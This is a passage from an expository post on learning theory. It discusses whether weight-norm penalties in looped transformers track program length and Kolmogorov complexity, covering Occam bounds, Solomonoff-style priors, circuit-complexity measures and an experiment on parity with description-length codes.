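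Ordinary weight decay is at the other extreme. The earlier case with 60,000 training examples implied a width of 0.18, far larger than the spacing between the numbers a computer can store near zero. Under that code, even zero weights take many bits, and the norm term measures the sizes of the weights instead of counting them.

### The guarantee on new data

The program from the first half of the proof also gives a code length for the Occam bound. Suppose a looped transformer fits all n training examples and halts on every input. Then, with probability at least 1 − ε, its error on new data is below

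(S log₂ S + cS + ln(1/ε)) / n,

where c is a constant that Musat doesn't calculate. The number of zero weights doesn't appear, and neither does the product of the layers' norms that made the spectral bounds so large. With S = 1,000 and 60,000 examples, the first term alone gives 17%. If c were 5, the bound would be 25%.

For the networks people usually train, the bound is vacuous. With a million non-zero weights, S is at least a million, so the first term is at least about 20 million bits. Storing the weights in a plain file at 16 bits each would take only 16 million bits.

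### How far is the limit?

Musat's formula is exact only in the limit of long programs, and the construction in the proof approaches it slowly. For a program of a million bits, n/log₂ n is about 50,000, but the matrix in the proof has about 375,000 non-zero entries. Even for a trillion bits, the matrix has more than twice as many as the formula gives.

The reader is a bigger obstacle when δ is small, because about 9b of its weights have size 1. With p = 2, δ = 0.01 and a million-bit program, the stored program adds only 37.5 to the squared norm, while the reader adds about 22,700. The reader becomes negligible only when log₂ n is much larger than 90,000, which means programs longer than 2^90,000 bits. A better reader could lower this threshold, so the problem is a weakness of this construction and not necessarily of the theorem. But the proof doesn't show that the norm tracks program length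 in networks of realistic size.

The theorem also concerns only the smallest norm among networks that compute f. No algorithm can find this minimum in general, because knowing it would give the approximate Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can calculate. Musat proves nothing about what gradient descent finds, and AdamW doesn't minimise the loss plus a squared-norm penalty.

Musat expects the result to hold for most looped networks that are universal and have fixed-precision weights. Looped language models are becoming more common, and a transformer that writes out intermediate steps before answering is also universal. But the image classifiers in most experiments on weight decay don't loop, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

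I think the theorem makes it plausible that a norm penalty could favour short programs under the right conditions, but it isn't evidence that weight decay helps current networks for this reason.

### Random weights and random programs

Solomonoff's prior gives short programs a high probability. If a prior that favours small weights did the same, averaging over the weights of a looped network would approximate Solomonoff's method. Musat looked for a match between the two priors and found an obstacle.

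Suppose we draw every weight independently from the same distribution on the grid and make the network ever larger, possibly changing the distribution as it grows. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the probability that the norm stays below any fixed value goes to zero. This happens with a Gaussian of fixed width rounded to the grid, because a fixed fraction of the weights is then non-zero.

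If the expected number of non-zero weights approaches a finite value μ instead, almost no network outputs anything. To produce output, a network needs a neuron with a non-zero weight coming in and a non-zero weight leading to the output. A few non-zero weights scattered over a huge network almost never form such a path. For a network with d weights, the chance that it emits a symbol or halts on any input is at most about 2μ²/d. With 1,000 non-zero weights expected among a billion, the chance is at most about 0.2%.

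So the small-norm networks that matter in the theorem have almost none of the prior probability in either case. The simple functions could still be probable, because large-norm networks can compute them too. Musat leaves this possibility open. Mingard and colleagues found a strong preference for simple functions among random networks, but those networks had a fixed size and no loops.

We also can't assign probabilities directly to functions by making each probability fall exponentially with the function's smallest norm. The number of functions grows exponentially with K, while the norm grows only like K/log₂ K, so the probabilities would sum to infinity whatever base we chose for the exponential.

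Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, avoids the smallest norm and measures how many weights compute nearly the same function. Take a learner that predicts each label with the Bayesian average over all weights, and choose any reference network and a tolerance ε. The learner's total expected loss on N labels is then at most

−log₂(prior share) + Nε + (expected loss of the reference network) bits,

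where the prior share is the probability of all weights whose predictions stay within ε bits of the reference network's on every possible input. If the share is 2^(−10,000), the first term is 10,000 bits, however many labels follow.

Unlike the Occam bound, this one doesn't require the examples to come independently from one source. It still holds if a classifier learns from photographs of animals outdoors and then has to classify animals indoors. But the bound limits only the total, so much of the extra loss could fall just after the change. Requiring agreement on every possible input can also make the prior share much smaller than requiring agreement on average. Bushnaq uses a uniform prior over a box of weights, but the argument works the same way for a Gaussian.

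Bushnaq also asks whether replacing a prior over programs with a prior over weights would add only a fixed number of bits, as changing from one machine to another does. A universal machine can simulate a network, so a learner that averages over programs can probably match one that averages over weights to within a fixed number of bits. The converse is probably false for arbitrary architectures. Bushnaq at first expected the converse to hold for any network that can simulate a universal machine with limited time and memory, but could not prove it for transformers that write out intermediate steps. Musat's negative result doesn't settle the question, because it concerns networks that grow without limit.

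### Circuits instead of programs

For networks without loops, circuit size is a more natural measure of complexity. It is the number of AND, OR and NOT gates needed to compute a function. A program can repeat the same instructions a million times, but a circuit needs separate gates for every step. A function with a short program that runs for a long time may therefore need a very large circuit.

*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) relates circuit size to a measure of the weights of residual networks. In its simplest version, the measure R is the sum, over all weights, of each weight's size times how sensitive the output is to that weight. We can delete weights at random, keeping those with large products more often, and scale up the ones we keep so that each weight's average value is unchanged. To keep the typical error at ε, we need about R²/ε² weights. If R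 = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 weights, however large the original network was.

This argument is approximate, and Jacot's proofs use a more complicated measure. Both measures are weighted sums of absolute values, not squared norms. Rescaling a ReLU unit doesn't change R, because when rescaling doubles a weight, it halves the output's sensitivity to that weight. Jacot avoids the squared norm because in deep fully connected networks it behaves like a measure of rank and loses a kind of convexity that the theory needs.

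The convexity appears for functions that are hard to approximate, where halving the error requires more than four times as many gates. For these functions, Jacot defines a complexity based on circuit size and proves that the complexity of a sum of functions is at most a constant times the sum of their complexities. Finding small circuits normally requires something close to exhaustive search, but this result raises the hope that methods for convex problems could find them.

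Jacot's measure links weights to circuits more loosely than Musat's theorem does. Minimising it guarantees only a circuit no larger than about the square of the smallest possible size, so a function that needs 1,000 gates might get a circuit with a million. The measure also depends on how smooth the function is, and a sudden step isn't smooth, even though a circuit can compute it easily. Ebtekar and colleagues add that it isn't clear whether practical training minimises this measure.

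For very simple networks, the correspondence is exact. In *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025) use a one-to-one match between two-layer networks with discrete weights and logical formulas such as "(a and b) or (c and not d)". Musat describes these weights as having three possible values. If the values are −1, 0 and 1, the squared norm is again the number of non-zero weights. *Descriptive Complexity for Neural Networks via Boolean Networks* proves that, for a much broader class of networks, including ones with loops, a network's size and that of an equivalent set of logical rules are polynomially related, but this result doesn't cover the norm.

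### A code designed to match program length

Musat asks what an existing penalty measures. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) instead design a code for transformer weights so that the code's length matches the length of a program.

In their construction, most of the weights form a fixed interpreter, and the program is stored in a series of adjustable inputs placed before the real input. They prove that such transformers have codes whose total description length, as the networks get more layers and memory, exceeds that of any other two-part code by at most a constant. The constant doesn't depend on the data, but as with Kolmogorov complexity, it can be large compared with a small dataset.

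A mixture of Gaussians, used with bits-back coding, can serve as the coding prior for this purpose. All layers must share their weights, so that running for longer doesn't lengthen the description. Groups of weights must also share one mixture, so that the description of the prior doesn't grow with the memory. Positions beyond the end of the program take no bits, because their posterior can equal the prior.

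The code's length depends on where the network stores the program. Shaw and colleagues found that storing it in the ordinary weight matrices made the number of weights grow with the square of the program's length, and low-rank factorization wouldn't compress the matrices. Musat's matrix also has far more entries than the program has bits, but nearly all the entries are zero, so a sparse code for the matrix is short.

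Shaw and colleagues tested the mixture code on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. They compared training from random weights with training from weights they had constructed by hand.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the weights | Training accuracy | Accuracy beyond the training distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | – | 100% | 56.4% |
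| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Constructed by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The code ranks the networks correctly, giving the one that generalises a description about 3,200 times shorter. But training from random weights didn't find that network, even though the training objective was the description length itself. To look for the cause, Shaw and colleagues trained a two-layer network to copy its input. Training from random weights again failed to find the short description. The mixture prior had collapsed to a single peak, while the prior in the hand-constructed solution had several narrow peaks.
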